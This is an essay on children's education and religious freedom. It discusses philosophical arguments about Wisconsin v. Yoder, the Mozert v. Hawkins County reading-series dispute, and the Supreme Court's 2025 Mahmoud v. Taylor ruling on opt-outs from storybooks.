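The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the best-known argument for protecting such children in his essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He began with rights that only adults can exercise, such as the right to choose a religion. A small child cannot use these rights yet, but other people can destroy them. In Feinberg's example, cutting off a two-month-old's legs would violate the infant's right to walk down a public sidewalk, even though the infant cannot walk yet. Parents and the state must therefore hold such rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them. These "rights-in-trust" make up the right to an open future.

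Feinberg applied this to schooling, arguing that an education that fits a child for only one way of life closes off the others. A boy educated this way may become a pious Amish farmer, but he will find it hard to become an engineer, a physician or a lawyer. Feinberg thought education should send children into adult life "with as many open opportunities as possible".

In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) reports with some surprise that Feinberg sided with White rather than Douglas. Feinberg thought that the difference between eight and ten years of school was minor for the child but possibly crucial to the survival of the Amish, and he concluded that the decision was not mistaken.

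Bandman finds this inconsistent. Teenagers who stop after the eighth grade are unlikely to come back for the eleventh and twelfth, which colleges normally expect, so they may lose much more than two years of learning. He would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom from interference. But Wisconsin required attendance only until 16, so even if the state had won, an Amish pupil could have left without a diploma, and it is uncertain how many would have stayed to finish.

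Whether Feinberg contradicted himself depends on how much the right requires. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), Millum distinguishes three versions. The strong version protects, as far as feasible, every option that an adult might permissibly choose. The moderate version protects a reasonable range of skills and options, and the weak version protects only the growth of the child's capacity to make decisions. Feinberg's wording supports both the strong and moderate versions, and losing two years of school would violate the strong one but might be compatible with the moderate one.

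Millum thinks Feinberg's method commits him to the strong version. An adult's freedom of religion or occupation covers all the choices within it, so if children hold the same freedom in trust, the method gives no reason to treat some choices as more important than others. But the strong version is hard to believe. Suppose a church admits only people who were baptised as infants, and a father declines its offer to baptise his daughter. His refusal means she can never join that church, yet few people would say he has violated her rights.

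Millum also thinks the comparison with the infant's legs is misleading. Amputation injures the child immediately and takes away the ability to walk, rather than just limiting where the child can walk. A girl who misses the ninth grade can still make up her own mind, though she has fewer options to choose from.

Millum's other objection is that respect for autonomy concerns the decisions people actually make. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, his permission counts even if he would refuse tomorrow, and a young child has not yet made any decision for others to respect. This objection is less convincing when nobody can undo the result. A woman whose parents irrevocably promised her in marriage when she was five could reasonably say at 20 that they had made her decision for her, although she had no opinion at the time. Leaving school at 14 falls somewhere between the two, and how close it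 comes to the marriage promise depends on how easily people can catch up later. White was optimistic about this, but Raley is not.

Millum finds it plausible that children are owed a moderate range of options, but he objects that the idea of an open future doesn't specify which options belong in the range. In *No right to an open future* (2025), he argues that there is no distinctive right of this kind, and that whatever is sound in such claims rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. On this view, supporters of compulsory high school for the Amish would have to identify what pupils learn in the ninth and tenth grades that they will need as adults and cannot easily get elsewhere, which Wisconsin's lawyers hardly tried to do.

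### Schooling for independent judgment

Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro's *Democratic Autonomy and Religious Freedom* (1996), a long critique of the ruling, treats parental authority as a trust held for the child's benefit. On this view, religious freedom protects a believer's control over her own life but does not give her power over anyone else's, including her child's.

Arneson and Shapiro then argued that children have a claim to an education that makes them autonomous, which Millum describes as "capable of critical reflection on their values". In their view, this benefits the child because anyone may grow up with mistaken beliefs about how to live, and a person who can examine those beliefs has a better chance of correcting them. It also benefits other citizens because voters in a democracy make decisions that bind one another, so each needs to be able to understand public questions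 and weigh different views. Arneson and Shapiro therefore thought that a citizen needs more than the law-abiding self-sufficiency that Burger had praised.

This argument avoids some of Feinberg's difficulties because it does not require anyone to count options. A young woman who can examine Amish life critically and then chooses it has received what she was owed. The argument also gives a reason not to rely on the children's testimony. If school is meant to teach pupils to question what they have learned at home, a pupil's agreement with her parents before that schooling cannot show that she doesn't need it.

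The difficulty is that nobody at the trial compared Amish teenagers with others on whether they examine their values, and many people finish high school without ever doing so. It is also unclear why the standard would apply only to the Amish. Many secular families and ordinary schools do little to encourage children to question the beliefs of the adults around them, and few people would want officials to test whether they do.

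### The case for parents and communities

Philosophers' views of *Yoder* often follow from their views about the purpose of a liberal state. In *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, Daniel Weinstock distinguishes two groups of liberals. One group thinks a way of life has value only if the person living it has chosen it or endorsed it after reflection. The other thinks it can have value without that, and tends to support a broad parental right to withdraw children from state education.

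William Galston is a leading member of the second group. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) he argued that there are many good ways to live and that a life of independent choice is only one of them. A state that insisted on raising every child for such a life would impose its own ideal on families who reasonably reject it. For many believers, raising children in the faith is also central to practising it, so a state that takes over the upbringing restricts the parents' own religious lives. As the review *After Autonomy* describes it, Galston objected to liberals who want the state to "force children to be free". He did not conclude that children belong to their parents.

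He thought a community could be undemocratic or illiberal internally, but only if its members had an effective right to leave, not merely a formal one. He thought this required that members know about other ways of life, can assess them, are free from anything like brainwashing, and can take part in at least one other way of life. These conditions are demanding, and the *Yoder* record could not have shown whether the Amish met them.

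Chandran Kukathas asks for much less. According to Rothschild, he defends wide autonomy for illiberal groups by appeal to a right of exit that a member can have even if she knows of no other kind of life. A court could apply this rule easily, since it would need to check only that nobody was physically or legally preventing a member from leaving, but the right would be almost useless to the people who most need it. Rothschild objects that theorists too readily infer consent when people stay. He also accepts that no right of exit can remove all the hardship of leaving, so judges would still have to decide how much hardship is too much.

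Shelley Burtt's *In Defense of Yoder* (1996), published in the same volume as Arneson and Shapiro's critique, based parental authority on what children need. This includes moral and religious guidance, which she argued parents are usually better placed to give than officials. On this view, parents who protect a child's faith may be serving the child and not just themselves. Burtt argued elsewhere that a religious education can itself develop independent judgment, because it gives children standards by which to criticise the culture around them. This is a useful reply to the assumption that high school produces free thinkers and Amish schools do not. An Amish teenager who can explain why she rejects consumerism may have reflected on her values more than a high school student who has never considered the question, but her community may have allowed her to criticise only outsiders.

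A more basic objection is that no upbringing leaves every option open. Ebels-Duggan, in *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing*, points out that good parents deliberately close some options, for example by trying to raise a child who could not seriously consider living as a complete egoist. Parents must therefore decide which options to keep open, and they can do so only by relying on their own beliefs about what is valuable. Amish parents who think their way of life is uniquely good do not see themselves as denying their children anything worth having. A critic who disagrees has to say that the Amish are wrong about this, and cannot claim to be neutral and concerned only with the child's autonomy.

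High school also opens some options while making others harder to choose, including Amish life, which was Burger's worry.

Ebels-Duggan's argument defeats the claim that an open future favours no particular view of the good life, but it does not show that the state may never require schooling, and she leaves that question unsettled. A legislature can admit that it is making a value judgment and still defend it. Some value judgments are also much less controversial than others. The Amish themselves teach reading and arithmetic, which are useful in nearly every kind of life. The dispute in *Yoder* was about how much schooling beyond these basics a child should have.

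Amish practice offers some support to both camps. Young people usually go through rumspringa, a period from about the age of 16 when they have more freedom and have not yet decided whether to be baptised. Defenders can call this a real choice. Donald Kraybill, the sociologist whose retention estimate Raley used, thinks it is not, because upbringing and social pressure "funnel them toward church membership". Steven Mazie, a political scientist who studied the custom, argues that defenders of toleration greatly underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires, and that defenders of autonomy do not appreciate how much the state would have to interfere to provide it. If he is right, two more years of high school would probably anger the community without securing a free choice.

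### A 14-year-old on the witness stand

Suppose a court adopts Douglas's rule and asks a 14-year-old Amish girl whether she wants to go to high school. Her father is the defendant. If she says yes, he loses his exemption, and she goes home with him that evening. The church cannot shun her, because she has not been baptised, but she may lose her family's approval at an age when she depends on them for almost everything.

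Suppose that 20 of 100 girls in Ruth's position want to go to high school, that 15 of those 20 would hide this in open court, and that none of the other 80 would pretend to want it. The judge would hear five girls say yes and 95 say no. Before Ruth speaks, there is a 20 per cent chance that she wants to go. If she says no, the judge learns very little, because 15 of the 95 who say no are hiding their wishes and the chance is still about 16 per cent. If she says yes, the judge can be confident that she means it, since she had strong reasons not to say so.

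These numbers are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever only one of the two answers would have bad consequences for the person giving it. Frieda Yoder's testimony had this weakness. Emily Buss, in *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* (1999), points out that Frieda answered leading questions in open court with her family's minister in the audience. In a passage that Rothschild quotes, Buss calls the exercise "in all likelihood, a meaningless display". Frieda may well have meant what she said, but she would probably have said the same thing if she hadn't. Douglas therefore had little reason to treat her father's case differently from the other two.

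It would help if the judge spoke to Ruth in private, with her own lawyer present, and asked open questions. If only five of the 20 girls who want to go still hid it, 15 would say yes and 85 would say no. The chance that a girl who said no secretly wanted to go would fall to about 6 per cent. But Ruth's answer can stay secret only if the result does not depend on it. If her father loses his exemption after the interview, her parents will know what she told the judge.

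Ruth's answer may be sincere and still reflect how little she knows. She has never been inside a high school, and most of what she has heard about it comes from people who disapprove of it. But a doctor's son who says he wants to go to college is also repeating what he learned at home. A court that discounted Ruth's answer only because her upbringing shaped it would have to discount his too.

The alternative is to require schooling whatever Ruth says. All 20 girls who want high school would then get it, and none would have to oppose her parents in court. But the 80 who do not want it would also have to attend, and parents who believe it is wrong to send them would have to do so. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on which mistake does more harm. A girl who attends unwillingly is free at 16, before the usual age of baptism, though the Amish would say she has missed the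 years in which she should have learned to live as they do. A girl who stays at home unwillingly can return to study as an adult, if she can find the money and has the confidence to try.

Asking children what they want cannot replace a minimum education for everyone, because a six-year-old has no informed opinion about school. A minimum would protect children whatever their answers, and White said he would have seen the case very differently if the Amish had refused all schooling. The state could require a basic education for all and also let a teenager who wants more ask for it privately. If she told a judge she wanted more, the judge would have good reason to act on it, but if she said she didn't, her answer would not prove that the minimum was high enough.

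Even then, a court that ordered Ruth to attend school could not make her family welcome her at home. Judges often interview children in custody disputes, where the parents disagree and whatever the child says is likely to please one of them. Ruth's parents agree with each other, so if she said she wanted to go to school, she would probably displease both.

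## Mozert v. Hawkins: objections to a school reading series

The parents in *Mozert v. Hawkins County* asked for much less than the Amish fathers in *Yoder*, who wanted to keep their children out of high school altogether. They were born-again Christians in Tennessee who wanted their children to stay in the public schools but skip one series of reading books. A federal trial judge ruled for them in 1986. In 1987 an appeals court reversed his decision, holding that a school does not burden pupils' religion just by making them read ideas that offend it. All three appeals judges sided with the school board, though one disagreed with most of the majority's reasoning.

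### Seventeen categories of objection

Early in 1983 the Hawkins County school board adopted the Holt, Rinehart and Winston reading series for the first eight grades. The schools taught "critical reading", which required pupils to evaluate what they read and compare its ideas, as well as recognise the words. Teachers of the first four grades used the books throughout the day alongside other subjects, while older pupils had a separate reading period.

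At the start of the next school year, Vicki Frost found a story about telepathy, "A Visit to Mars", in her daughter's sixth-grade reader. She objected on religious grounds to any teaching about telepathy, so she kept reading. She spent more than 200 hours on the series and sorted the passages that offended her into 17 categories, according to Chief Judge Lively's opinion in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987). The categories included evolution, secular humanism, pacifism, magic and false views of death. She put a passage that described Leonardo da Vinci's creative mind as coming closest to "the divine touch" under "futuristic supernaturalism", which she defined as teaching "Man As God". Bob Mozert, another parent, also objected to stories about women known for their achievements outside the home.

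The political theorist Stephen Macedo, in *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right*, thinks some of the parents' complaints are not worth taking seriously, and some of the families' own pastors disagreed with them. But Frost said her main objection was to the message of the series as a whole, and that complaint had some basis. The families counted 47 stories that referred to a religion or grew out of one, of which only three were Christian and none was Protestant.

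At first most of the schools dealt with the objections informally. The principal of Church Hill Middle School let objecting pupils leave the room during reading and work from an older textbook in the library or an office. Two elementary schools also excused pupils from the Holt books. Another school refused and sent the children home, according to *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, an article on the case by the law professor Nomi Stolzenberg (1993).

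These arrangements lasted about six weeks. In November 1983 the board voted unanimously to end them and require every pupil to use the series. The objecting children refused, and their schools briefly suspended several of them. A few days after the vote, Frost went to take her daughter out of the reading class, and police arrested her for trespassing.

On 2 December 1983, seven families (14 parents and 17 children) sued in federal court. They said that reading the books violated the children's beliefs and that letting the children read them violated the parents' beliefs. Concerned Women for America, a national group opposed to secular humanism, supported the suit, and People for the American Way helped the school district.

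Judge Thomas Hull at first dismissed the case without a trial because he thought exposure to offensive ideas could not by itself violate the Constitution. The appeals court sent it back because the two sides disagreed about basic facts. Before the trial, the board conceded that the families' beliefs were sincere. The families conceded that the state had a compelling interest in educating children, but not that it had one in making them all use the same books.

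After eight days of testimony in 1986, Hull changed his mind. He compared the families to Adell Sherbert, because they had to choose between reading the books and giving up a free public education. He thought the state could teach reading without imposing one series on everyone. Tennessee had approved other readers, some of which the families found acceptable.

Hull ordered the board to excuse the plaintiffs' children during the reading period and give them somewhere else to study. Their parents would teach them reading at home, and had agreed that the children would take the same statewide reading tests as other pupils. Hull also awarded the families $51,531, mostly to repay what they had spent on other schools and on the lawsuit. The order covered only these children and left the books in place for everyone else, but it drew sharp criticism. In *Opting Out of Reading Class in Tennessee*,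 Remes (1986) called it a particularly regrettable example of how courts confuse the First Amendment's clauses on religion.

### Exposure and compulsion

On appeal, Lively concluded that a school does not burden pupils' religion by making them read or hear ideas they find objectionable, if it does not require them to affirm those ideas or act on them.

He reasoned that in cases where the U.S. Supreme Court had found a burden, the government had pressed people to do something their religion forbade or to declare something they did not believe. South Carolina had pressed Sherbert to work on her Sabbath. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), schools had required Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag, which they regarded as worshipping an image. By that reasoning, Sherbert would have had no case if she had complained only of repeatedly hearing about people who worked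 on Saturdays.

Suppose a class reads a story in which a witch casts a spell. In Lively's view, a teacher may require a pupil to read the story and discuss why the witch cast it. But the teacher may not make the pupil chant the spell if her religion forbids it, or punish her for saying that the Bible condemns witchcraft. The teachers' manuals for the Holt series suggested exercises such as acting stories out, but Lively found no proof that any of the plaintiffs' children had to do these exercises. He added that pupils asked to comment on a story were free to give a biblical interpretation.

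The lack of proof is less significant than it seems, because most of these children stopped using the books within months of the start of the school year and so had little experience of how their teachers would have used them.

Lively also doubted that any ordinary reading course could satisfy the parents. Frost testified that she could accept occasional references to ideas she disliked, but that any presentation of some themes, including evolution, feminism and magic, would offend her beliefs. She and Mozert also objected to stories about other religions unless someone told the children that those religions were wrong. A public school that complied would violate the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which bars the government from promoting a religion.

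Frost said that her family could not accept other religious views "on an equal basis with ours". Lively answered that schools may teach civil tolerance, meaning living peacefully with people of other faiths, but not that all faiths are equally true. He found no sign that Hawkins County had tried to teach the latter. The distinction is sensible, and the families did not object to civil tolerance, but it is harder to apply to a whole reading series. After reading dozens of stories, a child might come to think that all religions are equal, even though no single story makes that claim.

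Lively's main distinction has a more obvious weakness, because reading is an act and a religion can forbid it. Hull had found that the families' beliefs compelled them to avoid the Holt series. Lively replied that the witnesses had said only that the books "could" or "might" lead children to conclusions contrary to their faith. That fits some of the testimony but not the complaint, in which the families said that reading the books was itself a violation. Stolzenberg objects that Lively never showed that the families had no religious duty to avoid the books. She also thinks he could not explain why reading aloud should count as conduct when reading silently does not. She notes in his defence that the families mentioned a biblical duty only in passing.

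Lively thought *Yoder* was the only Supreme Court precedent that might support the families, and he limited it to its facts. He saw no threat to the survival of a separate community like the Amish, because the Tennessee parents wanted their children to acquire all the skills needed in modern society. The parents could also avoid the Holt books by sending their children to church schools, whose textbooks and curriculum the state was forbidden to regulate, or by teaching them at home.

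Wisconsin had accepted private schools too, so the existence of an alternative does not by itself distinguish Mozert from Yoder. An alternative matters only if the family can use it without violating its faith, and the Tennessee parents could. Oddly, this reasoning counts parents' willingness to take part in public schooling against them. The Amish objected to every high school and won a complete exemption, while the Tennessee parents accepted nearly everything the public schools taught and could not get their children out of one class.

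Since Lively found no burden, he did not have to decide whether the board had a compelling reason to insist on the books.

### Whether the board could justify its rule

Judge Cornelia Kennedy agreed with Lively but wrote in her concurring opinion that the board would have won even if the books did burden the families' religion. Her first reason was that pupils could learn critical reading only by discussing morally difficult stories and forming their own judgments about them. The parents objected to their children making such judgments wherever they believed the Bible gave the answer, so they would have objected to any series that taught critical reading.

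Kennedy's next concern was order in the classroom. Ideas from the readers came up in other lessons. A science class, for example, might discuss a story about evolution. Teachers would have to learn the families' long list of objections and either avoid those subjects or send the children out each time one arose. She also feared religious division if some pupils left a core subject every day because of their faith. She thought families of other religions would then ask for their own exemptions, making the school system impossible to run.

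Judge Danny Boggs also voted for the board, but he rejected almost all of this. He pointed out that the schools had tried several accommodations and that the board had produced no evidence of bad effects. He thought the board would surely have presented such evidence if it existed.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against Kennedy's prediction of disruption. Most of the arrangements lasted only weeks and covered few children, so they could not show what would happen over eight grades or after other families made their own requests. But under the compelling interest test the state has to prove its case, and the board could have learned more by letting the arrangements continue.

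Boggs was also unconvinced that the children would miss out on critical reading. Their grades were good, and they tested at least as well as the average pupil in the state. When the board's lawyer asked its reading expert whether children with such results must be learning what the state wanted, the expert replied that critical reading was very difficult to measure. Boggs thought it unfair for the board to accuse the families of failing to learn something it could not define and would not test.

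Questioning a text may be a real skill even if it is hard to measure, and a child who reads well may have had little practice in it. But Hawkins County, like Wisconsin in *Yoder*, could not show what the children would miss.

On the question of burden, Boggs compared the Holt series with the Index of Forbidden Books, a list of works that Catholics could not read without committing mortal sin until the 1960s. A school that made a Catholic pupil read one of those books would plainly be requiring her to do something her religion prohibited. He saw no reason for a different result if a person's church was smaller or had no official list. He also thought it did not matter that the distinction the families drew was hard to follow. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court had protected a Jehovah's Witness who refused to work on tank turrets but was willing to make steel that might end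 up in weapons.

He thought the Tennessee families faced a greater cost than Sherbert, who had stood to lose one or two thousand dollars at most. The county spent about a fifth of an average household's income on each pupil. Even the modest fees at the religious schools some of the children attended roughly doubled an average resident's state and local tax burden.

He nevertheless voted for the board, explaining that the Supreme Court had almost never used the Free Exercise Clause to overrule a school board's choice of curriculum. If boards had to justify every refusal to accommodate a pupil, judges would be supervising a system that voters were supposed to control. He thought only the Supreme Court should make so large a change.

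He wrote that under this rule a school could expel pupils who refused to read the King James Bible as literature. Jewish pupils could not object on free exercise grounds to books that gave an overwhelmingly negative view of Jews, provided the books did not teach religious doctrine. He chose these examples to show that the rule did not apply only to fundamentalists. Parents who disliked the curriculum could try to change it through politics, but that is a weak remedy for a small group that has just lost a unanimous vote.

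Stolzenberg calls Boggs's reason for ruling against the families "slightly mysterious" and doubts that free exercise places no limits on a curriculum. Still, Boggs was more candid than Lively about the loss to the families. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1988 and did not rule for parents objecting to reading material until 2025, in a dispute over storybooks. Post Alley's *The Crusade Against Ignorance* (2025) contrasts that dispute with *Mozert*.

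### Whether neutral teaching can undermine a faith

The county's school superintendent said the parents misunderstood the difference between exposing children to an idea and promoting it. Stolzenberg argues that this response dismisses the families' most challenging claim, that evenhanded exposure can itself change what children believe.

A teacher might present several religious beliefs without saying which is true, then ask the pupils what they think. A girl from a fundamentalist family would learn that her parents' faith is one opinion among several and that she is entitled to judge it. She may decide that her parents are right, but she would then hold the belief as her own considered opinion, having previously just taken it to be true. Many teachers would be pleased with that result, though her parents might see it as the beginning of doubt.

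On this view, Lively's assurance that pupils were free to give a biblical answer did not address the parents' objection, because they wanted their children trained to give the correct answer rather than left free to choose one.

Whether schools have this effect is uncertain. Stolzenberg discusses research collected by the legal scholar Tyll van Geel, who found little evidence that schooling changes pupils' political beliefs. She replies that the studies did not measure the subtler change that worried the families, where a child keeps a belief but comes to see it as open to dispute. She assumes that schools have some influence but families can compete with it, which seems reasonable. If the influence were very small, the parents would have had less to fear, but the board would also have had less to lose by excusing their children.

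Some supporters of liberal education accept her description. *Liberal indoctrination and the problem of community* (1997) defends teaching through critical exposure but concedes that this indoctrinates pupils into a particular way of forming beliefs.

Stolzenberg does not conclude that the families should have won. She points out that the families confused a child's right not to be indoctrinated by the state with the parents' right to pass on their own beliefs. The two can conflict, since parents who want exclusive control over what a child learns about religion are not protecting the child's freedom to decide. She thinks the main schools of political philosophy cannot settle the dispute because they all treat religions as beliefs that people happen to hold, and the parents objected to having their faith treated that way.

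Macedo accepts that the reading programme interfered with the parents' efforts to teach their religion, but he denies that this made the programme wrong. People raised in different faiths will later share political power over one another, so they need to understand each other and respect each other's equal rights. He does not see how schools can teach this without telling children about the religions their fellow citizens practise.

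Macedo was answering the writer Stephen Bates as well as Stolzenberg. Bates, who wrote a book about the dispute, argued that the First Amendment requires the state to treat all faiths as equally valid but leaves each citizen free to consider other faiths heretical. Macedo agrees that citizens have this freedom, but he thinks that a democracy also depends on citizens who support its basic principles, and that it may use its schools to produce such citizens.

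He is too quick to place Stolzenberg among those who favour accommodation, since she leaves open whether the Constitution should forbid this kind of influence. His positive argument is stronger. It explains why a public school may teach about many religions against some parents' wishes, but it explains less fully why every child had to use the Holt books. The county could have taught the same lessons from another approved series, although Kennedy was probably right that some of the objections would have applied to any book that taught critical reading.

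Macedo also thinks *Mozert* may be a harder and more important case than *Yoder*. The Amish are few and mostly stay out of politics, whereas fundamentalist Protestants are numerous and politically active, so what their children learn matters more to everyone else. That is true, but if courts followed this reasoning, religious groups would do better by withdrawing from public life than by taking part in it.

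The political theorist Amy Gutmann also defends civic education, with more emphasis on the child. In a passage from *Democratic Education* (1987) quoted by Stolzenberg, she argues that children belong to both a family and a state, so neither may claim complete authority over their schooling. In *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship* (2021), she says that publicly funded schools should prepare every child for equal citizenship. She criticises groups that claim absolute authority over their "own" children and treat them as a means of passing on a culture.

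Gutmann had also written that mutual respect takes nothing from children who are not yet free to make their own choices. Stolzenberg replies that a child may be committed to her parents' way of life long before she can choose it, and that becoming estranged from them is a loss. Stolzenberg seems right. A nine-year-old who starts to doubt what her mother says about God has lost something, even if she gains something too. Gutmann could answer that the gain is worth it, and she accepts elsewhere that such trade-offs exist, saying that no education can maximise both individual freedom and civic virtue (Gutmann 1993).

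The two defenders of civic education disagree about how much a liberal state should assume. According to Van Norden (1995), in *Van Norden Reviews Macedo*, Macedo prefers a "political" liberalism that does not depend on the ideal of an autonomous life. Some theorists hope that this leaves more room for religious parents. Gutmann (1995), in *Civic Education and Social Diversity*, argues that it often does not. *Mozert* supports her, because Frost's daughter would have had to read much the same stories whether the school taught critical reading to prepare voters or to help people direct their own lives.

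### What happened to the children

Most of the plaintiffs' children left the county's public schools. Some studied at home, and others went to religious schools or to public schools elsewhere. One boy returned because his family could not afford an alternative. Even after the board's vote, teachers made some accommodation for two children, either excusing them from the stories or writing on their worksheets that they did not have to believe the stories.

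For the children who left, the board's rule defeated its own purpose. Under Hull's order they would have missed the reading period but attended other lessons with classmates of different faiths. Tennessee did not prescribe what children learned in church schools or at home, so those who left might encounter fewer of the ideas that Macedo and Gutmann want future citizens to meet. At oral argument the board said it was better for everyone if these children were not in its schools. Boggs noticed that this contradicted the board's claim of a compelling interest in educating them.

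The board's refusal to allow opt-outs is easier to defend if it kept the children of other objecting families in the reading class. Suppose 100 families, each with one child, dislike the readers. If the board allows opt-outs, all 100 children miss the reading lessons but stay for everything else. If it refuses, perhaps 80 stay and read the books, while 20 leave the schools entirely. The refusal is much harder to justify if 80 leave and only 20 stay. In Hawkins County, most of the 17 children in the lawsuit left, but parents who are willing to sue are probably more willing than others to change schools. The judges did not say how many other objecting families stayed.

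None of the three appeals opinions considered what should happen if a child disagreed with her parents about the books. The children were plaintiffs too, and the complaint relied on their beliefs as well as their parents', but *Freedom of Religion and Children* (LaFollette, 1989) describes the suit as a claim about the parents' religious freedom. Justice Douglas's proposal in *Yoder* would have been difficult to follow here because the Holt series began in first grade, when most pupils are about six.

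## Mahmoud v. Taylor: the Supreme Court extends Yoder to classroom lessons

In June 2025 a group of religious parents in Maryland won what the Tennessee families in *Mozert* had sought, which was to keep their children in public school but out of lessons that used certain books. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Montgomery County school board had probably violated the parents' free exercise rights when it stopped allowing opt-outs from storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The majority relied mainly on *Yoder*, which lower courts had rarely applied to anyone but the Amish. Parents have since used the ruling to challenge school vaccination laws and a California policy on pupils' gender identity. The vaccination challenges have failed in the appeals courts that have ruled on the point, while the challenge to the California policy has had more success.

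### Five storybooks in Montgomery County

Montgomery County has just over a million residents and, by one survey, is the most religiously diverse county in America. In 2022 its school board added books with LGBTQ characters to the English curriculum because the existing books had none. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the lawsuit concerned five of the added books, approved for children aged about 5 to 11. In *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl worries about losing her favourite uncle's company when he marries his boyfriend. In *Prince & Knight*, a prince turns down a series of women and marries the knight who helped him fight a dragon. In *Born Ready*, the family of a child named Penelope assumes that Penelope is a girl until Penelope tells them otherwise.

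Teachers could choose how to use the books but could not leave them out. The board said there would be no explicit teaching about gender identity or sexual orientation in elementary schools, but it expected discussion and suggested answers for teachers to give. If a pupil said a character couldn't be a boy after being born a girl, the teacher might say that the comment was hurtful. If a pupil said that being gay was wrong in her religion, the teacher might reply that not everyone believed this and that people could respect each other anyway.

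At first, schools told parents when they would use the books and excused children whose parents objected. In March 2023 the board announced that it would end the notices and opt-outs after that school year. An official said teachers could not handle the growing number of requests without seriously disrupting lessons, and that letting children leave would expose some pupils to stigma. More than 1,000 parents signed a petition against the change. Hundreds, many of them Muslim or Ethiopian Orthodox, went to board meetings.

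Three couples and an association of parents and teachers sued. Tamer Mahmoud and Enas Barakat, who are Muslim, had asked their son's school to excuse him from *Prince & Knight*, and the principal had let him sit outside the classroom. After the board's decision, they moved him to a private school. A Catholic member of the association withdrew her daughter, who has Down syndrome, and expected to pay at least $25,000 a year to replace her lessons and therapy.

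The parents asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to protect them until the case ended. The trial judge refused, and a divided appeals court agreed, partly because nobody had shown how teachers were using the books. On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed. It ordered the board to tell the plaintiffs in advance whenever teachers would use these books "or any other similar book" and to let their children miss the lesson. The board later agreed to pay $1.5 million in damages and restore opt-outs under a court-enforced agreement, according to Bastion Daily.

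### The majority's test

Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote for the majority, took his definition of a burden from two phrases in *Yoder*. A school burdens parents' religion if its teaching would substantially interfere with their child's religious development or pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs and practices they want to pass on. On this view, raising a child in the faith is itself a religious practice, so a school can burden it without making anyone say or do something their religion forbids. Lively had required that kind of compulsion in *Mozert*.

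Judges have to apply this definition case by case. They look at what the parents believe, what the school requires and how old the children are. They also consider whether the school presents the material neutrally or in a way that is hostile to the parents' beliefs and pressures pupils to conform.

Alito thought the storybooks were meant to teach children what to celebrate. *Prince & Knight*, for example, ends with the whole kingdom cheering the two men's wedding. He wrote that a high school student might understand that a popular practice is not necessarily right, but a young child probably would not. He thought the teachers' authority and the suggested answers added to the pressure.

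The parents only had to show that their religious exercise would be burdened if teachers followed the board's instructions. They did not have to prove what had happened in any particular classroom. The board had said it would use the books without telling parents when, and Alito thought it unrealistic to make parents rely on what small children reported afterwards.

Some of the board's supporters argued that the parents could use private schools or teach their children at home. Alito replied that free schooling is a public benefit, and the state cannot make people accept a burden on their religion to receive it. The Court had reasoned similarly about unemployment benefits in *Sherbert*. Alito also noted that Maryland requires children to attend school and that many parents cannot afford a substitute. Many private elementary schools in the county charged $10,000 or more a year, and parents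 who used them still paid taxes towards public schools that expected to spend about $22,644 on each pupil. Boggs had made much the same point about cost in *Mozert*, and it is hard to answer, because the right would otherwise protect only parents who could afford an alternative.

The lower courts had treated *Yoder* as a special case for the Amish, relying on Burger's remark that few other groups could have made such a showing. Alito thought the remark reflected how much the Amish had asked for. They wanted to withdraw their children from all conventional schooling after a certain age, so they had to show that such schooling as a whole threatened their religion. Parents who want their children to miss a few lessons need to show only that those lessons threaten their religion.

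This is a sensible way to turn *Yoder* into a general rule, and it removes much of the advantage that *Yoder* gave to old, self-sufficient communities. It is less convincing as an account of what Burger meant, because he also praised the Amish for proving their long history and the quality of the training they gave teenagers. Alito did not ask the Maryland parents to prove anything comparable.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined Alito's opinion but also wrote a concurrence that gave history a larger role. He thought the board's interest was weak partly because teaching young children about sexuality and gender was so new. He contrasted this with the parents, who were devout Christians and Muslims, not people with a recently discovered theory of child-rearing. If other judges adopted this approach, members of a new religion could again find it harder to win than members of an old one.

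The Court then had to decide how strong a justification the board needed. Alito held that a burden "of the same character" as the one in *Yoder* triggers the compelling interest test, now usually called strict scrutiny, even if the rule is neutral and would otherwise be exempt from the test under *Smith*. He said he didn't need to decide whether this was a hybrid rights case, which avoided a theory on which appeals courts disagree. But judges now have to decide which burdens have the same character as the one in *Yoder*.

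Alito accepted that schools have a compelling interest in orderly lessons but did not think the board needed to refuse every opt-out to protect that interest. State law already let parents withdraw children from a unit on family life and sexuality. Schools also taught many other pupils separately. Nearly a quarter of the county's elementary pupils were still learning English, and many schools taught them outside the regular classroom for part of the time.

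### Whether the schools did more than expose children to ideas

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority had created a right to avoid ideas. She relied on the flag-salute case, *Barnette*, in which the Court had distinguished making Jehovah's Witnesses salute from teaching them about the salute or having them remain passive while others performed it. She thought that distinction allowed the storybooks, because the board's policy barred teachers from asking pupils to change their views.

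Justice Sotomayor's strongest precedent in dissent was *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), in which Native Americans had objected to a federal road through land they used for rituals. The dissenting justices in that case had quoted the same phrase from *Yoder*, "a very real threat". The majority replied that they had misread *Yoder*, because its result depended on Wisconsin compelling the Amish to act against their religion. Alito answered Sotomayor that *Lyng* concerned the government's internal affairs, while schools exercise direct authority over children. That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why the Court treated the phrase as a test in 2025 after refusing to do so in 1988.

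Alito also denied that the case involved mere exposure, citing the suggested answers. Sotomayor objected that he had left out part of the exchange he quoted. In the example, a pupil begins by saying "That's weird", and the teacher replies by asking the class not to use negative words about people's identities. She is right that the omission makes the guidance look harsher. But another suggested answer was that people "make a guess about our gender" when a baby is born, which presents a disputed view as fact. The guidance therefore had teachers do more than tell children that gay and transgender people exist and deserve kindness.

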